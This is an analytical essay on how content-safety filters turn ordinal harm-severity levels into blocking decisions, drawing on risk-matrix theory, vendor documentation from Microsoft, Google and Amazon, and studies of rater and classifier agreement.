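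Cox's first lemma implies that a harm filter that looks up both a probability level and a severity level, as one of Google's blocking methods in effect does, will allow some items with a higher expected harm than others that it blocks. This holds if items can fall anywhere within the matrix's cells, unless the filter blocks everything or nothing. The filter has only two "colours", block and allow, so a blocked cell must share an edge with an allowed one somewhere in the matrix. For example, a filter that blocks only if both values are above 0.5 will block an item with severity 0.55 and probability 0.55 (expected harm 0.30) but allow one with severity 1 and probability 0.45 (expected harm 0.45). Finer levels can make such reversals smaller but can't remove them. A third action, such as sending borderline items to a human reviewer, could at least separate what the filter blocks outright from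 what it allows outright.

### Combining several levels into one

Filters often assign several severity levels to one item, such as one for each harm category or each message in a conversation. Suppose safe, low, medium and high are numbered 0, 2, 4 and 6. One conversation contains three messages rated 0, 0 and 6, and another contains three rated 2, 2 and 2. The table compares the two conversations under this numbering and two others that keep the levels in the same order.

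| Rule | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 5, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | equal (2 and 2) | all-low conversation worse (1.7 and 3) | conversation with a high worse (33.3 and 1) |
| Sum | equal (6 and 6) | all-low conversation worse (5 and 9) | conversation with a high worse (100 and 3) |
| Maximum | conversation with a high worse | same | same |
| Number rated medium or above | conversation with a high worse (1 and 0) | same | same |
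| Number rated low or above | all-low conversation worse (1 and 3) | same | same |

The results of the mean and the sum depend on the numbers assigned to the severity levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't fix. These two rules can also disagree when conversations differ in length, because adding harmless messages lowers the mean but leaves the sum unchanged. The maximum and the counts don't depend on the numbering, but counts depend on the level at which counting starts, which someone has to choose on other grounds.

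*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) catalogues every rule that remains valid when the levels are relabelled, including the median and the maximum. Any of these rules that returns a level on the same scale, treats all ratings alike and never gives a lower result when a rating rises must either pick the rating at a fixed place in the order or ignore the ratings altogether. An operator with five categories therefore has only five such rules that use the ratings, from picking the highest to picking the lowest. Blocking when at least two categories reach medium uses one of them, because it is the same as blocking when the second-highest rating is medium or above.

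Categories can also have different weights without any arithmetic. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) describes a weighted maximum, which caps each category's rating at a chosen level before taking the highest. An operator could cap profanity at "low" and leave violence uncapped. Under all these rules, mild harms don't accumulate. A hundred messages rated low have a maximum and a median of low, even if together they amount to a campaign of harassment. The international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote lists a similar limitation for risk matrices, that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one.

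Using the maximum rating requires levels that mean the same in every category, and it is also sensitive to error. If each of ten raters independently gives a safe item a high rating 5% of the time, the maximum will be too high for about 40% of safe items.

Multiplying levels is no safer than averaging them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI provider that scores hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, a rare but grave hazard that is hard to detect scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, the same as a common but trivial hazard that is equally hard to detect. The evaluation also found it unclear how the provider scores each factor. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns radiation treatment with particle beams, also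 multiplies three ratings but acknowledges that this product lacks formal validity without well-defined intervals.

Changing the formula that combines likelihood and severity can also change how risks rank. Wall reproduces a US Army matrix whose printed scores equal 0.4 times the likelihood level plus 0.6 times the severity level, and notes that nobody explains the weights. An almost certain but negligible event (levels 5 and 1) scores 2.6, and a likely event of marginal severity (levels 3 and 2) scores 2.4. Multiplying the levels instead gives 5 and 6, which reverses their order.

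One remedy is to estimate the spacing of the levels from data. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), which is about rating the performance of AI models, warns that treating ordinal scores as evenly spaced leads to systematic reversals that more data can't fix. It recommends the many-facet Rasch model, in which the probability of a score of k is proportional to

exp( Σₘ₌₁ᵏ (θ − δ − α − τₘ) )

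Here θ is the ability of the AI model, δ the difficulty of the task, α the strictness of the judge and τₘ the threshold for moving up to score m. The thresholds needn't be evenly spaced. For harm ratings, a similar statistical model could correct for lenient raters, who make items look milder than they are. But the spacing it estimates describes how readily raters move from one level to the next. Raters might find it easy or hard to tell an insult from a bomb threat, whatever the ratio between the harms.

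### What applies to a single severity cut-off

Filters that compare one severity level with one cut-off avoid this arithmetic, and renumbering the levels doesn't change their decisions. Renumbering also can't fix a bad ranking, such as one that puts a joke above a real threat. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves that applying a strictly increasing function to a set of scores never changes which item scores highest, except through how ties are broken.

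Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices, grouped by five stages: choosing the factors, rating them, combining the ratings, ranking the results and making a decision. The four problems in the combining stage are undefined arithmetic, arbitrary formulas, components that dominate the result and neglected correlations. A filter with a single severity level has nothing to combine, so the first three don't apply. The eight problems of the rating stage mostly remain, including range compression, vague definitions, lost uncertainty and biased or inconsistent raters. The jump at a boundary also remains, where a tiny difference in content changes the level and therefore the decision. Arbitrary thresholds remain too, although Krisper grants that someone also has to choose a threshold for quantitative methods. The advantage of those methods is that people can state the threshold in real units, such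 as the chance of losing a given sum.

The fourth problem, neglected correlations, can still cause errors, because an item's violation probability varies whether or not the filter reports it. On a risk matrix, the rule "block medium severity and above" is a vertical line that blocks everything to its right, even in the bottom row, where probability is lowest. Cox's second lemma rules this out, which explains why the severity filter in the earlier example blocked a message with an expected harm of 0.5 and allowed one with 0.9. A threshold on probability alone is a horizontal line and makes the same kind of mistake in the left column, where severity is lowest. A severity cut-off avoids the problems Cox's lemmas identify only if the classifier is about equally sure of every item it rates.

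### Replies to the critics

Cox concluded that risk matrices "should be used with caution", which is milder than one might expect from the mathematics. Talbot (2023), a risk consultant, defends the matrices in *Yet another article about risk matrices*. Talbot agrees with Cox's conclusion but argues that critics test badly designed matrices, noting that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two matrix in practice.

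This reply is partly right. The permitted three-by-three and four-by-four matrices both get Cox's negative-correlation example right, because their colour depends on the lower of the two levels, and when frequency and severity have a fixed sum, the risk rises with the lower value. But the matrices can fail on other trade-offs. In the three-by-three matrix, the green hazard with severity 1 and frequency 0.3 was nearly twice as risky as the yellow one with both values at 0.4, and that pair is negatively correlated too. The matrix therefore underrates a hazard of the highest severity, which is the worst place for a safety filter to err. Good design also seems to be uncommon, at least in oil and gas, where JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that most of the papers examined coloured their matrices inconsistently.

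Talbot adds that negative correlation is a challenge for every method of risk assessment. That is true of managing such risks but not of ranking them, because anyone who has the numbers 0.6, 0.15, 0.4 and 0.35 can multiply them and get the order right.

*AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risks, defends ordinal severity on different grounds, arguing that the distances between psychological, financial and physical harms may not be meaningfully quantifiable. This is a good reason not to invent precise numbers, but it doesn't settle where a cut-off belongs. People also usually know more than the order. Most would accept that a workable plan for a massacre is more than ten times as bad as an insult, even if they couldn't say whether the ratio is a thousand or a million.

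Logarithmic axes use that kind of rough knowledge. Each level covers a fixed ratio, so the matrix can include both small and enormous harms. On a scale from 0 to 1000 divided into three equal levels, harms of 20 and 300 would both be low. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives examples of levels a factor of ten wide, such as 1 to 10 deaths (with injuries counted as fractions of a death) and a yearly probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, argues that logarithmic axes distinguish better between hazards whose risks vary widely and alleviate "some of the limitations" of linear ones.

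Logarithmic levels do help, though some limits remain. The equal-risk curves become straight lines on logarithmic axes but still slope downwards, so a red cell still can't touch a green one. The lemma about the lowest row and column no longer holds if the lowest levels have lower limits above zero, so a rare catastrophe can then be red. The lemma applies again if the lowest probability level means "anything below one in a million". Errors are also limited in size. If each level spans a factor of ten, the risks within one cell can differ by up to a factor of 100. If the matrix ranks hazards by the sum of their two level numbers, a lower-ranked hazard can be up to ten times as risky as a higher-ranked one. For example, a 90% chance of 9 units of harm ranks below an 11% chance of 11 units, although its expected harm is 8.1 units and the other's is 1.2.

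Adding level numbers makes sense here because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original values. The reply works because the scale is no longer purely ordinal, since someone has judged that each level is about ten times as bad as the one below. It does not apply to a filter that reports "low", "medium" and "high" without such a judgement.

Defining levels numerically doesn't guarantee that events will be put in the right ones either. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) defines likelihood levels a factor of ten wide and illustrates them with familiar events. It puts being dealt a straight flush in poker between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and four of a kind one level lower. The odds are actually about 1 in 65,000 for a straight flush (counting royal flushes) and 1 in 4,165 for four of a kind, so each hand belongs in the other's level. The same kind of mistake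 can happen when estimating the chance that a message will lead to an attack, which is much harder to calculate than poker odds.

Some defenders of risk matrices value the discussion they prompt more than the ratings. Julian Talbot (2018) credits matrices with promoting "robust discussion" and keeping workshops on track. According to the 2023 defence, organisations should decide how to spend resources at a later stage, using other evidence as well. Where organisations work this way, much of Cox's criticism is answered. A team drawing up a content policy might well benefit from arguing about which cell a type of message belongs in. But a filter has no later stage. It turns each message's severity level directly into a decision, and nobody is there to notice if a rating looks odd.

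The benefits of risk matrices for discussion are also poorly documented. Leveson knows of no scientific evaluation of the matrix's accuracy or predictive power, as she writes in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, and Talbot complains that there is little research on its benefits. Talbot's observation that many successful organisations use matrices is weak evidence, since unsuccessful ones may use them just as much.

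Risk matrices also have support in AI safety. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from other industries and "strongly recommend" risk matrices to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks). They favor matrices because they are easy to use, make different risks comparable and help staff explain priorities to managers and auditors. Their recommendation doesn't extend to automatic blocking, because it is meant for companies comparing a limited number of large risks, and they advise using several techniques together.

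They also suggest giving severity more weight than likelihood. This makes sense for catastrophes, but choosing how much more weight requires a judgment about how large the harms are. Another suggestion is to add a level, "global", above "catastrophic". This would reduce some of the range compression, but 100 million deaths and a trillion deaths, which they mention as clearly different outcomes, would presumably both be rated global.

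They concede several limitations, and the most troublesome for filters is that ratings depend on how finely someone divides the risks. Splitting one risk into several gives each part a lower likelihood or a milder consequence, which may lower its rating, even though the total risk is the same. Suppose a response has a 30% chance of containing exactly one of three equally likely kinds of dangerous advice. A filter with a single category for dangerous advice and a threshold of 20% would block it. If the developer replaced that category with three narrower ones and kept the threshold, each would score 10% and the filter would allow the same response.

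## How commercial filters turn levels into blocking rules

Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell filters that sort content into a few ordered levels and let the customer choose where blocking starts. Their documentation is the best public evidence of which rules companies have deployed, but the companies revise it often, and some pages contradict each other.

### A cut-off on severity alone

Microsoft's filter, Azure AI Content Safety, rates text from 0 to 7 in each of its four categories. Microsoft intends the number to show "the severity of the consequences of showing the flagged content". The filter can merge neighbouring levels, so that 0 and 1 become 0 (safe), 2 and 3 become 2 (low), 4 and 5 become 4 (medium), and 6 and 7 become 6 (high). Customers get this four-level version by default, according to Microsoft's *Text Operations*, a reference page for programmers. Microsoft's *Harm categories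 in Azure AI Content Safety* gave the same text levels in September 2024 as the company did in November 2025.

For the OpenAI models it hosts, Microsoft sets the default cut-off for both prompts and responses at medium in all four categories. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* lists the defaults for some other models in its catalogue as medium for text models and low for image models. In the earlier example, blocking at medium and above let through item A, the cryptic message.

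Microsoft's four-level scale for sexual content compresses the range at the top. Its highest level includes both solicitation of commercial sex and child sexual abuse material. The full scale puts solicitation at level 6 and extreme or illegal content at level 7, but the four-level version reports both as 6.

This doesn't matter in a filter that blocks from medium up, which blocks both anyway, but it does when the right cut-off lies inside the level. For example, an advertising site in a country where sex work is legal might want to allow solicitation but must still block child abuse material. Microsoft's most permissive setting blocks both, and turning the filter off, which requires the company's approval, allows both. Even the full scale wouldn't help much, because level 6 also includes rape and other violent sexual abuse, which a cut-off at 7 would allow.

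Some of the definitions also rank content questionably. For violence, Microsoft rates instructions for a violent act that could cause mass harm as medium severity, and content that "references" stalking or forced labour as high. If the classifier followed these definitions literally, a filter that blocks only high-severity content would block a passing reference to stalking and allow the instructions. The classifier may not follow them that closely, but operators have little other information to use when choosing a cut-off.

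The lower levels of the scale seem to reflect how sensitive a subject is as much as how harmful the content is. The low level for hate includes positive descriptions of identity groups as well as prejudice against them. Microsoft's examples of low-severity images include a representation of the "No Hate Speech" movement, which a cut-off at low would block. The low level for self-harm includes both people seeking professional help and instructions for drastic and unhealthy weight loss. Most operators would want to allow the help-seeking and block the instructions, but no cut-off on this scale can do that because both are at the same level.

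Using all eight levels allows finer cut-offs, which can help or hurt. WSO2, a software company whose product connects applications to Microsoft's filter, sets default cut-offs of 4 for hate, 5 for sexual content, 3 for self-harm and 4 for violence. On the full scale, Microsoft's example of level 3 for self-harm is a message from someone asking for advice after a friend's suicide. WSO2's default would block that message, although Microsoft's lets it through.

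### Blocking on either of two scores

For each category of harm, Google Cloud's filter gives a response two scores between 0 and 1, one for probability and one for severity. It converts each score to one of four levels: negligible, low, medium or high. The default blocking method is called SEVERITY, but it uses both scores and blocks a response when either one reaches the chosen threshold. This is the resulting matrix for the threshold BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH:

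| | Negligible severity | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | block | block | block | block |
| Medium probability | allow | allow | allow | block |
| Low probability | allow | allow | allow | block |
| Negligible probability | allow | allow | allow | block |

The filter's decision depends on the higher of the two levels, whereas the colours in Cox's consistent matrices depend on the lower. The filter therefore blocks a response with negligible probability and high severity, but allows one with medium probability and medium severity.

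Whether this reverses the order of expected harm depends on how much worse high severity is than medium, and on how small a "negligible" probability is. Suppose the probability scores are accurate. The blocked response has the higher expected harm only if

harm at high severity / harm at medium severity > probability of the allowed response / probability of the blocked response

Google's sample outputs include one medium probability, 0.716, and ten negligible ones, which run from about 0.0000006 to 0.229. If the blocked response has a probability of 0.229, high-severity harm needs to be only 3.1 times as bad as medium-severity harm. For other negligible scores in the sample, the required ratio is 6.5 at 0.110, about 28,000 at 0.000025, and about 1.2 million at the smallest score.

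The first two ratios are plausible, since a workable plan for an attack is surely more than seven times as bad as a moderately abusive message. A ratio of 28,000 might be right for help with a weapon of mass destruction, but hardly for the worst harassment. The filter treats all these probabilities the same because they share a level.

Getting the order right is also the weaker test. In the earlier example, blocking a safe item meant a loss of 10 units, allowing a medium-severity item a loss of 20, and allowing a high-severity item a loss of 1000. With those weights, a response that has an 11% chance of high-severity harm and is otherwise safe has an expected net loss of about 101 if allowed, so blocking it is correct. The response that is medium on both scores has an expected net loss of about 11.5, so blocking it is also correct. If the probability of high-severity harm were 0.000025, blocking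 would be a mistake unless the weight for high severity were above about 390,000.

Very large harms can't justify the top row of the matrix. The filter blocks a response with high probability and negligible severity but allows one with medium probability and medium severity. If the high probability is 0.954, as in another of Google's samples, blocking the first and allowing the second is right only if medium harm is less than 1.33 times as bad as negligible harm, which would make the two severity levels barely worth distinguishing.

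In practice, few responses may fall in the bottom-right cell. In Google's samples, nine of the ten ratings with negligible probability also have negligible severity, and the other has low severity. Google defines severity as "the magnitude of how harmful a model response might be". It is unclear from this definition whether a low probability of harm also lowers the severity score. If it does, blocking on severity alone is more reasonable than it appears from the matrix.

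Google also blocks some of the worst content, such as child sexual abuse material, with filters that are separate from the graded levels and that customers can't adjust. This is a sensible answer to range compression, because no cut-off that a customer chooses can let such material through, but it works only for harms that Google has listed in advance.

The graded filter's levels hide differences that its scores show. In the samples, Google labels a severity score of 0.285 low and scores of 0.308 and 0.434 medium, so the level changes over a gap of 0.023 but not over one of 0.126. If all three responses had negligible probability, a filter set to BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE would allow the first and block the other two. Google describes its scores as rounded to one decimal place, although the samples show many more digits. After rounding, 0.285 and 0.308 would both be 0.3, and a developer couldn't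 see why the filter treated them differently.

These samples are weak evidence of where the boundaries lie today. In June 2026, Google showed one set of scores below a code sample that called Gemini 2.5 Flash. By July, the code called Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the scores were exactly the same. Google says it may change the filter with each new version of a model, so the samples may come from an older filter.

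### Blocking on probability alone

When customers instead set the filter in the Google Cloud console, a web interface, it uses only the probability score. The "Block few" setting there blocks responses with a high probability of harm, whatever their severity. Google's Gemini API for developers also blocks on probability alone, as the example of the two robot sentences showed.

A response with negligible probability and high severity would therefore pass in the console and the developer API, but Google Cloud's default method would block it at the same threshold. A team that tests prompts in the console and then launches its product through the Google Cloud API may end up with a different blocking rule from the one it tested.

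Many customers may use none of these rules, because Google turns the adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google says in the developer guide that these models are safe enough for most uses without the filters. The Google Cloud documentation lists the default as "off" in one place and BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE in another.

Amazon's levels express confidence that content is harmful, though they look like severity grades. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a statement classified as hate with HIGH confidence is very likely to be hateful. The level doesn't depend on how hateful the statement is, so a plain insult could get HIGH and a coded message about an attack could get LOW.

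In Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, customers choose a filter strength for each of six categories. LOW strength blocks only content that the classifier flags with HIGH confidence, MEDIUM strength also blocks MEDIUM-confidence detections, and HIGH strength blocks even LOW-confidence ones. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives an example in which the filter detects violence with LOW confidence and would block the text because the strength is HIGH.

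Setting filter strength by category fits the two-outcome threshold fairly well. An operator who thinks missing violent content is much worse than missing an insult can choose HIGH strength for violence and LOW for insults. This choice accounts for severity only as an average for each category, so the same threshold still applies to a description of a slap and a plan for a massacre.

AWS also doesn't attach numbers to the confidence levels. Suppose an operator decides that a miss is nine times as bad as a false block, which puts the blocking threshold at a 10% probability of harm. The documentation doesn't show whether 10% counts as LOW, which HIGH strength would block, or as NONE, which no setting blocks.

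### Settings called "high"

A setting called "high" is the strictest filter at Amazon, where the word describes the filter's strength, and the most permissive at Google, where it describes the content that the filter stops. Microsoft uses both meanings.

| Setting | What it blocks | Strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock: HIGH filter strength | low, medium and high confidence | strictest |
| Google Cloud: BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH | only high probability or high severity | most permissive, short of no blocking |
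| Microsoft: severity threshold of High | only high severity | most permissive, short of off |
| Microsoft: "High blocking" in the web portal | low, medium and high severity | strictest |

In June 2026, Microsoft's table of severity thresholds labelled the Low setting "least restrictive" and the High setting "most restrictive". These labels contradict the behaviour described beside them, because Low flags everything from low severity upward, while High flags only the most severe content. A general guide from Microsoft used the same labels and listed "High blocking" as a possible cause when the filter blocks a customer's legitimate content.

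Microsoft's advice is also confused. In May 2026, the company recommended that customers start with a restrictive filter by choosing "higher severity thresholds" and then adjust downward. If thresholds work as the table describes, a customer who followed this advice would start with the most permissive filter and make it stricter. In December 2025, Microsoft had correctly called filtering at low, medium and high the "strictest" configuration.

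The likely cause is that the web portal names its settings by how strongly they block. According to *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails*, a third-party guide, "High blocking" in the portal stops content of low severity and above, while "Lowest blocking" stops only high severity. Kumar (2025), a customer who ran into the mismatch in September 2025, describes in *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI* spending four hours with Microsoft's support staff, who recommended the high setting to let more severe content through. When Kumar tried it, the filter blocked more. This is one customer's report, but it matches the portal's wording.

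In Microsoft's content moderation for Windows, as described in July 2025, the "low" setting returned only content at severity levels 0 and 1, which made it stricter than the default, "medium". Microsoft's guide was inconsistent about level 3. According to one line, the default returned levels 0 to 3, but according to another, which explained why "high" was unavailable, the system blocked level 3 and above.

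A customer who picks the wrong direction may not notice quickly, because names such as "low" and "high" don't indicate what rate of blocked messages to expect. If the settings came with an expected rate, the customer could more easily notice a filter that blocked far too many or too few.

### Combining categories in working code

Microsoft applies a separate cut-off to each category, but developers can combine the ratings before comparing them with a threshold. Mozilla's any-guardrail, a code library for running safety filters, lets them use either the highest severity in any category or the mean of all four, according to its guide *Azure Content Safety*. The library approves the content if the result is below a threshold, which is 2 by default. The table shows both options at that threshold.

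| Severity for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 6 | 6, block | 1.5, allow |
| 0, 0, 0, 7 | 7, block | 1.75, allow |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, block | 2, block |

When the library uses the mean of the four ratings, it blocks a text with low ratings in every category but allows one rated 7, the worst possible, for violence and 0 in the other three categories. No single category can trigger a block, because even a 7 adds only 1.75 to the mean. The library also reports on each category separately, so it would mark violence as "triggered" in the second text and still approve it.

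Lowering the threshold to 1 would fix the worst of this. The library would then block any text whose four ratings add up to at least 4, so one medium rating would count the same as two low ones. They would count the same because Microsoft labels low as 2 and medium as 4, and different numbers in the same order could change that.

The default is the maximum, which avoids these problems. But the default threshold of 2 also blocks low-severity content, which makes the library stricter than Microsoft's own default.

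The library also divides severity by 7 to produce a score between 0 and 1. In the source code that *Azure Content Safety* reproduced in February 2026, the library didn't request Microsoft's eight-level output, so the highest rating it could receive was 6. The worst content would score 6/7, or about 0.86. A developer could easily mistake that for an 86% probability of a violation, although the score doesn't measure probability.

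### Error rates and consequences

Vendors document what their filters do with a rating but give little information about how often the rating is wrong. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* explains that there is "no universally applicable estimate of accuracy", because performance depends on the customer's data and use. That is true, but a company can still publish error rates on a few described datasets. The section of Mozilla's guide for benchmark results on the Microsoft filter was still empty in November 2026.

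Microsoft instead advises customers to measure false positives and false negatives themselves and adjust the cut-off until the balance suits them. It suggests starting with about 50 examples per category. That is enough to find large faults, but a filter that catches all 50 harmful texts in a test could still miss up to about 6% of harmful texts in general, at the 95% confidence level. Microsoft also doesn't break the suggested counts down by severity.

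Some of the tools make such measurements easier. Amazon's filter has a "detect" mode, which reports what it finds without blocking anything, so a customer can compare its results with human judgements before launch. Google's comparable setting, BLOCK_NONE, returns the scores and lets the developer decide what to block, but it isn't available to every customer. Google's "off" setting returns no scores.

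Microsoft also recommends using its filter to support human judgement and warns against relying too much on automated decisions. A reviewer could catch some of the errors that a cut-off causes. But the default filter for its hosted models blocks a request when a rating reaches medium, and the documentation doesn't show how many customers have people review those decisions.

Even complete error rates would not measure the harm that follows a decision. A person who asks for help and gets an error message may find help elsewhere or give up, while someone who asks for help with an attack may rephrase the request and succeed, or may have had no serious plan. Operators need estimates of these outcomes to set the weights for allowing and blocking, but none of the three companies' guides provides them.

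## Experiments with graded harm classifiers

Researchers have published more about errors than the vendors have, but mostly about their own graded classifiers. A severity cut-off can work only if people and models assign the levels consistently. Some experiments also compare classifiers that report levels with those that report a violation probability or a score from 0 to 100.

### Agreement between people

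Experts seem to agree better on narrow questions than on overall harm. For *SciHazard*, the benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, three doctoral candidates in the relevant field rated each of 173 answers from AI models. Their agreement on overall harm, rated from 1 to 5, was 0.568 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On two narrower properties, rated from 1 to 4, agreement was 0.811 for "executability" (how workable the instructions are) and 0.768 for "net-new risk" (how much the answer adds to what anyone can already find).

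SciHazard attributes the gap to experts weighing the two properties differently when they have to give a single score. Part of the gap may also come from the rubric, which described the levels of overall harm with little more than "negligible", "minor", "moderate" and so on, but gave a concrete description of each level on the narrower scales.

Psychiatrists came close to full agreement when they had such definitions. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, used posts from a Reddit forum about suicide and four levels of risk:

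- Indicator: a mention of suicide with no clear sign of personal risk.
- Ideation: passive thoughts of death or significant distress, without a plan.
- Behaviour: active suicidal thoughts with signs such as considering a method.
- Attempt: a past or imminent attempt, or other immediate danger.

Three psychiatrists rated the same 20 posts independently. Each pair disagreed on only two or three posts, and never by more than one level. But 20 posts is a small sample, and all three psychiatrists work in the same hospital department.

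The general public is more divided. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries for *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (2021). In every country, perceived severity grew exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, but countries differed significantly in how they ranked the content. Age or income may not explain such differences, since *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) found that judgments of offensiveness varied between world regions even after accounting for raters' age, gender and socio-economic status.

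The exponential growth in perceived severity is evidence against treating severity levels as evenly spaced, although perceived severity is not the same as actual harm. The differences between countries are a more basic problem for a filter with one global scale. If users in two countries rank the same two items in opposite orders, no cut-off can suit both.

### Agreement between models

Language models can use the same scale very differently. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, had five models score 2,849 medical answers from 0 to 1 for each of seven kinds of harm. Nemotron used 28 different values, while OLMo used only seven, three of which made up 98.5% of its scores. Gemma's average score was 0.158, more than twice Ministral's 0.072, though Ministral had also written the answers, which may have made it lenient. Yet these two models' scores had the highest correlation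 of any pair, at 0.53. They agreed to some extent about which answers were worse but not about how bad they were, so the same cut-off would be much stricter with Gemma than with Ministral.

The system labels an answer critical if the median of the five models' scores reaches 0.4 for any kind of harm. But the models' instructions define scores from 0.2 to 0.5 as "acceptable", so an answer can be labeled critical even if all five models score it in that range.

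When a model didn't return a usable number, the system prompted it again and could eventually accept "low", "medium" or "high", which it converted to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Another module in the same software, not used for these results, converts them to 0.15, 0.45 and 0.8. A "medium" is below the cut-off under the first conversion but above it under the second. Fewer than 2% of the scores came from these words, so the choice of conversion probably had little effect on the results.

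Ding and colleagues built a benchmark called FlexBench to test filters under different policies. It has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses, which they sorted into five tiers: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. A language model first proposed a harm category and a tier for each item, with an explanation. Five annotators checked and corrected the proposals, then reviewed each other's work, and a senior annotator settled the remaining disagreements. This procedure raised the annotators' speed from about 25 items an hour to 90.

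The language model and the annotators agreed on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. People who correct a suggestion may be inclined to accept it, which would inflate agreement. However, Ding and colleagues report the same two figures for another exercise, in which people labelled 1,000 training items from scratch and the team compared their labels with those of Doubao-1.6-Pro. It is unclear whether both exercises gave these results. In the second exercise, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with people on only 51% to 56% of items. Doubao's 0–100 scores rose with the human tiers, with rank correlations of 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses, so many of its disagreements were probably small.

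Wang and colleagues trained guard models on SafeAtlas-VL, their dataset of requests and responses about images. The largest, with eight billion parameters, matched the dataset's severity label exactly for 71.5% of test items and came within one level for 96.6%. But most of the labels came from the verdicts of other guard models, so these figures mainly measure how well the new model reproduces those verdicts. When five people assigned levels to 600 items, the model matched the most common human choice exactly for 59.8% and came within one level for 91.7%. The dataset's labels agreed with people less often, at 52.5% and 83.8%.

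In the pairwise comparisons described earlier, people chose the riskier of two items. Their choices contradicted the labels mostly when the two items were labeled only one level apart.

| Distance between the two labels | Chose the item with the higher label | Called it a tie | Chose the item with the lower label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 61.8% | 22.4% | 15.8% |
| Two or more levels | 80.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

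The model's 0–100 scores show the same pattern. People disagreed with the model's ordering in 28% of pairs scored less than 5 points apart, but in only 3% of pairs scored at least 50 points apart. A filter that blocks at 50 treats items scored 48 and 51 differently, even though people would often disagree with how the model ordered them.

### Errors next to the threshold

People and models are usually off by one level when they misrate an item. Such an error changes a filter's decision only if the threshold lies between the two levels. With the weights from the earlier example, if the filter blocks at medium and above, rating a high item as medium adds no loss, because the filter still blocks it. Rating a medium item as low adds 20 units of loss, and rating a low item as medium adds 5. If the filter blocks only at high, rating a high item as medium adds 1000.

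The share of ratings within one level of the correct one is a poor guide to how many blocking decisions are right. If a classifier rated every medium item as low and made no other errors, all its ratings would be within one level, but a filter that blocks items rated medium or higher would miss every medium item.

The suicide-risk study shows how much threshold placement can matter. Krishnan and colleagues converted scores from OpenAI's moderation service into their four levels, and one version of this method rated 69 of the 123 behaviour posts as attempts. A service that sends every post rated behaviour or higher to a counsellor would still handle all 69 correctly, but one that calls an ambulance only for attempts would raise 69 false alarms.

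### Three policies on one benchmark

FlexBench compares classifiers with different kinds of output under three policies. The strict policy counts everything except benign content as unsafe, the moderate policy counts the top three tiers, and the loose policy counts only the high and extreme tiers. Half the items are benign, and each of the other four tiers makes up an eighth of the items.

The measure is F1, which combines precision, the share of blocked items that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe items that the filter blocks:

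F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two of the classifiers report severity levels. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) defined levels 0 to 4 separately for each of 11 topics. For privacy invasion, general discussion is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3 and instructions that someone could act on directly are level 4. They fine-tuned a separate language model for each harmful level to write training responses, and labelled each response with the level of the model that wrote it. Experts labelled the 988 test items. Ding and colleagues trained the other classifier on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with three severity levels.

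The table shows the average F1 over the three policies, in per cent.

| Classifier | Output | How Ding and colleagues set the threshold | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BingoGuard | severity level | best level for each policy on separate validation items | 74.2 | 76.6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | severity level | same | not tested | 76.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | violation probability | best probability for each policy on the validation items | 75.1 | 76.6 |
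| WildGuard | violation probability | same | 70.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | safe or unsafe | no threshold; instructions described each policy | 73.3 | 77.4 |
| FlexGuard | score from 0 to 100 | fixed at 20, 40 and 60 | 80.3 | 78.7 |
| FlexGuard | score from 0 to 100 | best score for each policy on the validation items | 81.8 | 80.3 |

Severity levels gave no clear advantage over a violation probability. BingoGuard and the PKU-SafeRLHF model did about as well as Qwen3Guard. FlexGuard did best, but its lead on responses was modest. With tuned thresholds, it was 2.9 points ahead of GPT-5, although the paper's text gives the margin as 9.64%.

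Some of the low scores reflect the threshold tuning as much as the classifier. With a tuned threshold, WildGuard had an F1 of 54.55 on responses under the moderate policy, exactly what a filter would score by blocking every item. Its own safe/unsafe answers, without a tuned threshold, scored 77.54. Llama Guard 3, another guard model, scored 66.67 with tuning on both prompts and responses under the strict policy, which is also the score for blocking everything. Its own answers scored only 48.28 on prompts and 59.35 on responses. If the tuned filter did block everything, it would have been unusable despite its higher F1.

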